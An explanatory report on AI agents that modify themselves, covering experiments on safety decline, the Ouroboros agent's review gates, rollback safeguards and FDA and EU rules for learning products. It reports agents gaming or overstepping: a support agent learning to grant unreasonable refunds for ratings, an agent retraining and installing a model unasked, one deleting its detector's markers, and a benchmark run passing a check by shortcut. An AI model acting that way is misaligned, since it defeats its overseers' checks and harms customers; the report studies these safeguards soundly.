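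A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations addressed that second question on a small scale. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain, but it was sudden, whereas self-training had reduced safety gradually over 200 steps. A company that tests its agent monthly might catch a gradual decline but miss weeks of bad refunds.

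The tool experiment gave each agent two tasks. In the first, the agent might write a tool, for example to unpack an archive of files. In the second, it could reuse the tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive designed to reach files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks, and the rate for each model ranged from 56 to 76 per cent. With 25 cases per model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is five cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and also had the lowest rate, so the ranking may be biased. The experiment also had no baseline, and some of the unsafe tools may simply reflect how often these models write insecure code.

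Agents were worse at rejecting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28 per cent of the copies.

The improved workflow may have refused less often because it made three separate attempts at each task and then chose among the answers. This is a sensible way to write better code, but the selection step preferred detailed answers, so it could pick a complete malicious program over a harmless imitation. If the attempts were independent and the final step discarded every refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did. With a starting refusal rate of 36.3 per cent, that gives 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, close to the measured 5.6. The match may be partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. But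 the calculation shows how rearranging an agent's parts can make it less safe, even if the parts themselves stay the same.

### How general the decline is

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings. The decline is also not universal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not become less safe. Agents may learn different things there than they do when every update is meant to raise a score for completed tasks, so the two findings are compatible.

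Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Instructions to check outside projects for danger worked better, raising one model's refusals from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64.0 before self-training. Keeping a copy of the original version would be a better way for an owner to get the original behaviour back.

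## Reviewing and undoing an agent's changes to itself

An owner who has kept an agent's original version can go back to it, but must first find out that the new version is worse. Irregular's agent installed its retrained model before anyone had checked it, so the owner would have learned of any damage only from its effects. Three safeguards can catch a bad change earlier. Someone can review each change before the agent adopts it, the process that picks the next version can reject any that fail safety tests, or the agent can try a change and keep it only if measurements show that it helped. Researchers published results on all three in 2026.

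### From a complaint to a commit

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that rewrites its own harness while it does other work. Version control records every accepted change to the agent's code, instructions and tools as a commit, which engineers can inspect or reverse. The agent can search for improvements as a separate task or respond to faults it meets in ordinary work. One instance, Hope, has been talking to the public since February 2026 through channels such as web chat, Telegram and email.

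People noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. Such complaints are only advice, because Hope decides whether a report describes a real problem and whether to act on it. This time it traced the duplicates to a path in the code that could send a message again, and it wrote a guard that blocks exact copies. The guard then had to pass the same gate as every other change to Hope's code:

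1. Automatic checks look at matters such as the version number and the size of the code.
2. The gate calculates a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the text.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's "constitution", a list of written principles. The change cannot pass if too few reviewers give a verdict.
4. The gate calculates the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if the text changed during the review.

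The guard passed and became part of the program that runs Hope's later conversations.

Hope found another fault by itself. One of its procedures has a model review the agent's whole program, and these reviews kept stopping as if the model were unavailable. They stopped because Hope was sending more text than the model could take in. Hope wrote a new procedure that estimates the size of the material and gives priority to files that many other files depend on. This repair is more delicate than the guard because it changes what the model reviews. If the review leaves out a file that few others use, a fault in that file may go unnoticed.

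### The reviewers and the protected parts

Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* does not require a person to approve a change. The project's documentation from April 2026 lists three model reviewers for each commit and a fourth that considers how the change fits the whole program. The owner can switch off the fourth. If the owner uses only one model provider, the default panel still has three reviewers but uses only two different models, one of which is the agent's own main model.

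Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of fault one time in five. Three independent reviewers would all miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³), but that could rise to 20 per cent if they had the same blind spot.

Some controls are outside the code the agent edits. A separate launcher starts and supervises the agent, and an operator's emergency command ends every process before the agent handles the command. The agent's ordinary tools cannot raise its spending limit. Members of the public cannot trigger a commit or a restart by asking for one. A change of model is also recorded for audit, since a new model may refuse different requests or cost far more without any visible change to the program.

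Other protections depend on the owner's settings. The strictest of three modes blocks all edits to the agent's code, another allows edits outside the protected files, and the most permissive also allows changes to protected files after review. The review code is in the repository that the agent edits. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission limits outside anything the agent can change. Ouroboros follows this advice for its emergency stop but only partly for its reviews. One reason for the advice, as Zhou and colleagues explain, is that if the criterion changes along with the agent, a higher score may reflect either change.

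The constitution has a protected core that the agent cannot delete. Its first principle is agency, which according to Joi Lab "wins all conflicts". The later version in Razzhigaev and colleagues' paper adds that the agent may not use its agency to bypass review, and that operators keep the final say over shutdown and rollback.

### Hope's first 161 days

By 6 August 2026, Hope had handled 222,474 public messages, dealt with about 3,600 people and spent $110,600 on models. It had 1,085 commits that changed its own program, and it had written 94.2 per cent of its commits itself. Reviewers had considered 1,522 attempted changes, and their recent block rate was 63.5 per cent. If every commit came from one of those attempts, the block rate over the whole period was about 29 per cent, so either the reviewers had become stricter or the proposals had become worse.

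A high block rate shows that the reviewers don't approve everything, but not how often they are right. The owners could measure that by submitting changes with known faults and counting how many are approved. Hope's register of recurring faults is meant to get each class of error fixed for good, but it lists 40 classes with 659 recurrences, about 16 per class. Counting recurrences separately before and after each repair would show whether the repairs worked.

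Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. Once, after nearly all of its uncommitted files disappeared, a rescue mechanism started before an operator reset the system. Such a mechanism is useful after an accident, but an operator may also want to wipe an agent's work on purpose. The researchers therefore argue that the supervising program must keep the power to stop or replace the agent, whatever recovery features the agent develops.

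Hope is a single lineage, as they point out. Another copy might have met different people, made different early changes and ended up with a different program.

### Benchmark scores

The team tested a frozen version of Ouroboros from a separate lineage, with self-modification switched off.

| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Best or matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 86.7% | 83.8%, with a different model |
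| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| CL-Bench (learning over a series of tasks) | 0.230 | 0.196, with the same model |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 58.2% | 59.4%, with the same model |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 78.2% | 78.8%, with the same model |

The team found in its own audit that one Terminal-Bench run had passed a weak check through a shortcut. It asked the benchmark's maintainers to disallow the run, and the score leaves it out. The remaining lead of 2.9 points is not much larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.4 points if both scores come from 445 attempts. The choice of model may also explain part of the lead.

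These results show that a harness with this history can compete with the best commercial ones. They provide little evidence of how much self-modification contributed, because they compare Ouroboros with other harnesses and not with its own earlier versions.

### Programs that became unsafe after passing every test

A reviewer judges a change when it is adopted, but the change may become unsafe later if the rules around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that needed permission before each protected action. In a typical task, a full permission check used 12 units, while checking whether the permission's version number had changed used one or two. A language model was told to rewrite each program repeatedly so that it used fewer units but still followed all the permission rules. The researchers kept the editing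 model fixed and started paired runs from the same programs, so they could isolate the effect of how the process chose between programs.

A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and reusing it until the version number changes. Programs that did this passed all the tests. After eight rounds, the researchers added a new kind of permission that could lapse when someone further up lost theirs. Such a lapse did not change the version number, so these programs went on acting without permission. The original program was still correct because it made a full check every time.

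The main experiment had 48 runs and used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. Both keep an archive of programs with their scores. When the researchers selected by recorded score, they got an unsafe program in 22 runs, and it was still the same program at round 100. All 22 archives also contained a correct program. In one run, the selected program dated from round 3 and had a recorded score of 0.108. That score was accurate when it was recorded, but nobody recalculated it under the new rules, which would have given the program a 0. The same archive contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

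All 22 cases came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two editing models. The problem is not specific to that model, because it also appeared with the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a different task built on a real permissions library.

In a parallel set of runs, the researchers recalculated every score at round 20. In the example above, the process switched to the program from round 13 before the model had written anything new. By round 60, none of the 48 selected programs failed the safety tests, compared with 22 under the old scores. On combinations of events that the tests had not covered, 3 were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

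Retesting has to cover the program that will run. In a related experiment with 72 runs, the researchers retested only the programs that the model was about to edit, and 22 unsafe programs stayed in use. When they retested programs before use, no unsafe programs stayed in use.

### Recovering from a failure

Up-to-date tests do not help if the process ignores their result. In each round, it tests the current program and two revisions, then follows the rule

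next program = the best one that passes, or the current program if none passes.

If all three fail, the unsafe program keeps running even though the tests have found it unsafe. This happened in 14 of the direct comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the current program restored it in none.

The success of a repair can also depend on which version of the program the model edits. The researchers gave models six rounds to repair each of 42 failed programs they had produced. When the models edited the failed program, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original program. The difference came mostly from one weaker model, Qwen3 Coder. With the two stronger models, at most one program stayed unsafe whichever version they edited.

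Restoring an earlier version is not always safe either. In another experiment, the new rules made every stored program wrong, including the original, so the only safe response was to stop until a revision passed. That took one round in 23 of the 24 runs and two in the other.

The safeguards reduced the savings but did not eliminate them. The following results come from 288 matched runs for each method, over 12 rounds of editing.

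| Method | Fully correct at the end | Reduction in running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the cheapest program that passes, with full tests only from round 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| The same, with a guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 253 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to an earlier program that still passes | 288 | 43.5% |

The guard prevented every unauthorised action, but some of the programs behind it failed to do permitted work. The reductions don't include the cost of testing, which exceeds the savings if each version handles only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the last two methods still cut the total cost by 35 to 37 per cent.

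Zhang and colleagues began with correct programs, wrote the permission rules themselves and assumed that the tests applied those rules correctly, but few companies can rely on all three. The team also looked at more realistic airline and retail conversations, in which a customer withdraws permission, and found no increase in unauthorised actions as the agents evolved. Agents changed by the editing method that had done worst in the main experiments proposed such an action in 16 of 168 cases before the changes and 14 after.

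### Trying a change before keeping it

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents write rules for themselves, such as an instruction to check a file's location before deleting anything. Only this text changes, so an operator can read and delete a rule. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, decides which rules become permanent.

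That program scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 as it goes along. If ten steps pass without progress while the score is still low, or the score falls more than 0.15 below its peak, the program looks for the cause and notifies the agent, which may then write a rule. To test the rule, the program replays up to three sessions that had the same fault and up to two in which something had gone well. If Δ is the change in a score, the rule becomes permanent only if

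Δ(faulty score) ≥ 0.05 in at least one failed session, and
Δ > −0.05 for every score in every replayed session.

Otherwise the program withdraws the rule, or tries again if the replay was inconclusive. Over 16 runs on three benchmarks with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program kept 1,244. Replays led to 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these, the rule had not cured the fault. In the other 211, the rule had helped with the fault but made something else worse, so it would have passed a test of the original fault alone. The replays covered at most two successful sessions at a time, so other harmful rules probably passed.

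The test is much weaker when replay is impossible, as it was on Terminal-Bench. There the program checked the next three sessions for the fault. If it had no record of how often the fault had occurred before, it defaulted to "every time", so one session without the fault was enough for a rule to pass. All 70 rules the agents proposed on that benchmark became permanent.

The agents scored higher on average with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small, and only two were clearly larger than chance would explain. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule, so the gains may come more from the rules themselves than from the selection. The system raised total costs by 72 per cent, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

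Rules that are acceptable individually can also do harm together. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell from 0.017 to zero, then became a deficit of 0.016. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much to read. A second check replayed stored sessions with all the rules in force, but it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, so it could not detect a small loss spread over many tasks.

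Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, give another reason to measure changes. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review 30 finished tasks and suggest changes to its harness, then tested 12 of the changes on later tasks. In seven cases the original problem recurred without the change, so they could compare results with and without it. Two changes eliminated the problem, one reduced it and four made no difference. Some of the changes also created extra work on unrelated tasks.

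An error rate that is acceptable for one trial can be too high for a long series, as with the sensor network's simulations. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) mentions methods that limit the risk of adopting harmful changes over repeated tests.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before adoption | Mistakes visible in the change, before they do harm | Faults the reviewers also overlook, and changes that become unsafe later | Reviewers' time, delay, and good changes blocked by mistake |
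| Safety tests as a condition of selection | Any unsafe behaviour the tests cover, even after new rules, if someone repeats them | Situations without a test | Writing and repeating tests, and some lost efficiency |
| Trial with rollback | Measurable side effects that nobody predicted | Rare failures, unmeasured harm and gradual decline | Slower work, and exposure to bad changes during the trial |

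Review is well suited to catching faults like the Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers. The remembered permissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer might reasonably have approved them under the old rules. To find that problem, someone had to repeat the tests after the rules changed. Tests are also limited, because an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", according to a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

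Rollback works best when a change's effects can also be reversed. Restoring an agent's old code does not unsend a message it has already sent. Changes that let an agent send money, delete records or contact people therefore need review and testing first, even if the old code is easy to restore. A trial may be enough for a change to how an agent formats its notes.

### Can people keep up?

All three safeguards can run without a person. One objection is that they will have to, because agents will change themselves faster than people can read the changes. Hope's record shows about nine and a half attempts a day. If each took roughly half an hour to review, a person would need a little under five hours a day to review them all, so one reviewer could just about supervise one such agent. A hundred such agents would need about 59 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day.

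The objection is therefore right about large numbers of agents. Owners can still decide what people spend their time on. They could require a person's approval for any change to permissions, tests or the review process, and leave other changes to models and automatic tests. People could also check a random sample of those other changes. If they examine 100 accepted changes and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all accepted changes are harmful. Up to about 32 of Hope's 1,085 commits could still be harmful, so sampling can measure how well the automatic reviewers work but cannot replace them. Sampling would also miss harm that comes only from many changes together, so someone has to test the whole agent as well.

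An owner can also limit how many changes an agent adopts in a day. Only adoption has to wait for the reviewers, so the agent can keep working with the last version that passes the current tests. The limit would delay useful repairs as well as harmful changes. Urgent repairs would need a faster route, and the AWS outage showed that the owner would have to practise using it.

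## How law treats products that change after they are sold

Even careful review lets some harmful changes through, and then somebody has to pay for the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine keeps learning after its sale, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Such machines are autonomic in the lawyers' sense because they change their own rules while in use. Lawmakers have since responded in two ways. Regulators approve certain changes in advance, and courts can make manufacturers pay for harm that a product learned to cause.

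### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

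A machine that learns in use has no fixed behaviour for a manual to describe. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that adjusts its walk to save battery power. It learns that galloping uses less power, and it runs into a child while galloping. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. In another example, the lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building. One leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it cannot predict what a lift will do at a particular time. It also cannot prevent every error, because the lifts learn by trying things out.

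Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can check completely.

### Paying without being at fault

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but under strict liability they can differ. It may be unfair to blame the robot's maker for the gallop but still fair to make the maker pay, since it earns money from the robots and can spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose the maker has sold 100,000 robots, one in 10,000 injures somebody each year, and the average injury costs 20,000 euros. The ten injuries would cost 200,000 euros a year,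 or two euros per robot.

Matthias argues that statistics cannot settle the question of responsibility, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that guarantees nothing about the next ride. He is right about the next ride, but an insurer needs to know only the average performance.

A harder objection, which Koops and colleagues discuss, is Curtis Karnow's 1996 argument that even strict liability requires a legally relevant cause, which usually means harm that somebody could reasonably have foreseen. When many adaptive programs interact across a network, there may be nobody who could have foreseen the harm. The strength of this argument depends on how precisely somebody had to foresee it. Even if nobody could have predicted that this robot would start to gallop in this flat, anyone could have predicted that a robot free to change its walk might run into someone,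 and a court could treat that as enough. Karnow's argument is stronger when programs from a dozen companies cause a loss together, because each company may have foreseen only its own part.

### The duty to set limits

The manufacturer also decides whether to sell the machine and what the machine may learn. It could cap the robot's speed, or program the lifts to go straight to any floor where someone has waited five minutes. Matthias presents a choice between using learning machines and giving them up, which leaves out the option of using them with such limits. He concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

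A speed cap rules out fast collisions but still lets the robot learn to cross a thick carpet. The robot's walk remains unpredictable, so the cap avoids Karnow's objection that making programs like the robot's predictable would make them useless.

One of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, hardly involves a responsibility gap. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely in exchange for more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a patient great distress, but the designers knowingly accepted this error, so the program did not acquire it by learning after the sale.

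### Could the software itself be liable?

Koops and colleagues consider three stages. They think courts could treat a software agent as its owner's tool in the near future. If a shopping agent then bought a camera above its price limit, the seller could hold the owner to the contract. The owner could reduce this risk by setting up a company to run the agent.

If agents became too unpredictable for that, a later stage would combine strict liability with limited legal personhood, so that an agent could make contracts and owe damages in its own name. It might pay those damages from a small commission kept on each transaction. Two German authors, Wettig and Zehendner, proposed a public register stating what each such agent may do and how far it is liable. They called such an agent an "Ltd. Agent". Full personhood, with criminal responsibility and something like human rights, would make sense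 only for a machine with self-consciousness.

A register would help a customer who cannot trace an agent's owner, but legal personhood for the agent adds less. An agent that keeps ten cents from each of 50,000 transactions has 5,000 euros, so it could not cover most of an 80,000-euro loss unless it was insured. The owner could buy that insurance even if the agent were legally a tool. Karnow proposed a registry of certified and insured agents, which would pay victims even when nobody could establish a legal cause. Koops and colleagues doubted that this would solve the problem of identifying an agent that keeps changing form. Self-modification makes the problem worse, because the program may have changed since it was certified.

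Matthias is still right that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a particular act, which matters in criminal law and to victims who want more than money. He is also right that control moves gradually from the maker to the environment in which a machine learns, so it can be hard to show who had how much control. But neither point means that the victim must bear the loss, or that the maker had no way to prevent it.

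### The FDA's plans for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that improves every few months would need it repeatedly. Since December 2022, section 515C of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers get planned changes authorised together with the device. They submit a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow it need no further application. The law covers many kinds of device. For those that use AI, the current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition.

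A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes. The second, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and install the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use.

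The agency illustrated this in 2024 with several hypothetical devices, including an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the program detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original. If a retrained model passes, the manufacturer records the change, updates the labelling and informs users.

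In the example, the FDA left the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer tests the original and the retrained model on separate sets of n emergencies. If p is the measured sensitivity of the original and q that of the new model, the 95 per cent confidence range for the change is roughly

(q − p) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

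The new model passes if the lower end of this range is above −3 points.

| Emergencies in each test | Original | Retrained | Lower end of the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 90% | −3.7 points | Fails |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | −2.6 points | Passes |
| 1,000 | 90% | 89% | −3.7 points | Fails |
| 2,000 | 90% | 89% | −2.9 points | Passes |

The model in the top row may be just as good as the original, but 500 emergencies are too few to show it. Under such a rule, a manufacturer with little evidence cannot install the update.

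Comparing each version with the original device also matters, because if each only had to stay within three points of the one before, ten updates could lower the sensitivity from 90 to 60 per cent and each might still pass. A similar rule applies when a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version before any changes under the plan, until the FDA has separately cleared a later version.

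### What needs fresh approval

Suppose the manufacturer finds that the retrained monitor can detect signs of instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan includes neither this change nor a method for testing predictions. The FDA draws similar distinctions in its other examples.

| Hypothetical device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
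|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Using a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that makes it significantly better at detecting abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a group of children that the plan does not mention |

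The ventilator example shows that a manufacturer must carry out a listed change in the way it promised. Otherwise the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer generally also needs authorisation to alter the plan itself. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition of the guidance also includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding whether a change requires a new submission.

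The plan for a device that modifies itself has to specify the kind of change, the test data and the sensitivity that the program must keep, as well as the objective. A program could meet the objective "reduce false alarms" by never sounding the alarm. An article in the National Law Review says that the FDA reviews the human-defined objectives that guide a device's self-modification, since it would be impossible to review every modification. That description is too loose because it omits the plan's other requirements.

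The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those changes. It also allows for local changes, so devices in different hospitals can change in different ways. Local changes are harder to test. If each hospital has 200 emergencies for each version, the confidence range in the monitor example extends 5.9 points either way, so no hospital could show that its own version is within three points of the original. Pooling results from 500 hospitals would give plenty of data, but the data would come from 500 different programs.

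### The AI Act's rule on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as programs that assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

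A provider could, for instance, plan to retrain a credit-scoring program every month on new repayment records, with the same inputs and fixed limits on its errors. If the provider later added customers' locations as an input, that change would be outside the plan. The program would then need a new assessment if the change affected its intended purpose or its compliance with the Act.

The AI Act differs from the American system mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews every change plan itself. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the high-risk systems the Act itself lists, including credit scoring, assess their own systems. An outside body may have to assess biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other laws.

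These duties do not yet apply in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for the Act's own list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It neither changed nor postponed Article 43(4), but that article has little to apply to until the provisions that define high-risk systems take effect.

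Systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a system that keeps learning. According to the Act's introductory notes, a significant change means much the same as a substantial modification, which depends on what the provider planned at the initial assessment. A system sold before the deadline may never have had that assessment. If authorities decide that ordinary learning leaves the design unchanged, a provider could sell one unit in November 2027 and keep selling a program that changes every month without any assessment under the Act.

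Another difficulty is that the Act has no express rule for an agent that modifies a high-risk system without being asked. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must then help it with documents, known weaknesses and technical access. This rule assumes that somebody makes the modification, but in Irregular's experiment, an agent retrained a shared model although nobody had asked it to. If this happened to a high-risk system, a court would probably attribute the change to the company that gave the agent the training tools and permission to install models.

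### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets stricter rules for learning software that protects people from injury. For example, a saw may have a camera that stops the blade when it detects a hand. If the detection software has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an outside body must take part in assessing the saw before the manufacturer may sell it. Manufacturers can assess many other machines alone.

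The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to retain for a year. The saw's software could therefore learn to recognise gloves, but not to wait longer before stopping the blade if the delay made an injury more likely.

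An FDA change plan lists what may change, while the Machinery Regulation mostly specifies what must stay true whatever changes. Engineers in the earlier example set the same kind of requirement as the Regulation when they guaranteed each application at least one server.

The Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union listed the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, but did not include Article 43(4). Machinery manufacturers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation, under which a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or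 greater risk that calls for significant new protective measures.

### Liability for what a product learns

Even an approved product can injure someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Both make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

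A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must now consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The directive's introductory notes come close to answering Matthias directly by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

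The directive also limits a defence that manufacturers had under the 1985 rules. They could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The maker of the galloping robot would have had a good case, because the robot learned to gallop in the customer's flat. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change, or if it can supply updates for the product, as most makers of connected products will be able to do for years after the sale.

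| What happens to the robot | Likely result under the new directive |
|---|---|
| It learns to gallop with the maker's own software and injures a child | The maker is liable if the robot was less safe than people could expect |
| An update from the maker removes the speed limit | The maker is liable for a defect that the update causes |
| The maker fails to supply an update needed to keep the robot safe | The maker cannot argue that the robot was safe when it was sold |
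| A dealer installs unauthorised software that makes the robot more dangerous, and resells it | The dealer counts as the manufacturer of the modified robot |

To make the maker pay, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If proof remains excessively difficult because the case is so technical, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This helps when a product learns, because a customer may be unable to reconstruct its state at the moment of the accident.

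The directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The executive stuck on the 34th floor could not use it to claim the value of a lost deal. A patient who became ill from anxiety after a false cancer diagnosis might have a claim, but would still have to show that the program was defective. A known and clearly stated rate of false alarms may not prove that.

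### When nobody could have discovered the defect

Manufacturers can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may restrict this defence, which is particularly important for learning software.

Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how a court describes the defect. The maker can argue that nobody could have discovered beforehand that this robot would learn to gallop at a certain speed on a wooden floor, but any engineer could have found by reading the design that it had no speed limit. Treating the missing speed limit as the defect fits the directive's purpose better, because otherwise the defence would be strongest for the least predictable products. This approach works less well for an agent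 that can write arbitrary code, since a claimant may find it hard to name the missing limit that would have prevented the harm.

The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. According to the introductory notes, continuous learning can amount to such a modification. If someone buys a robot in 2027 and its learning changes it substantially in 2033, the right to claim could last until 2043 instead of 2037. The parties would have to establish when the change happened, which is difficult if the robot changed a little every day and nobody kept the earlier versions.

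### Can a list cover software that rewrites its own code?

A plan for software that rewrites its own code could work like the plan in the monitor example, which permits a kind of change and fixes a test for the result. It might allow the software to rewrite the part that removes noise from the heart signal, provided the complete monitor passes the test. Nobody can list in advance all the programs the software might write, but the same is true of the possible weights of a retrained model, and the monitor's plan does not need such a list.

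Passing a test may show less about new code than about a retrained model. A model that learns from past patients usually performs similarly on new patients if they resemble those in the test. Rewritten code can contain a special rule for a situation that never occurs in the test data. It can also interfere with the measurement, as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it deleted the markers its detector relied on. The plan would therefore have to bar the software from changing the tests, the alarm log or the update procedure. The FDA's rule that changes to a plan generally need new authorisation provides this separation legally, but engineers would have to enforce it in the device.

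Repeated attempts add to the risk, as they did with the sensor network's simulations. The monitor's test has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a model that has truly lost three points of sensitivity. If software tests 40 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64 per cent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts.

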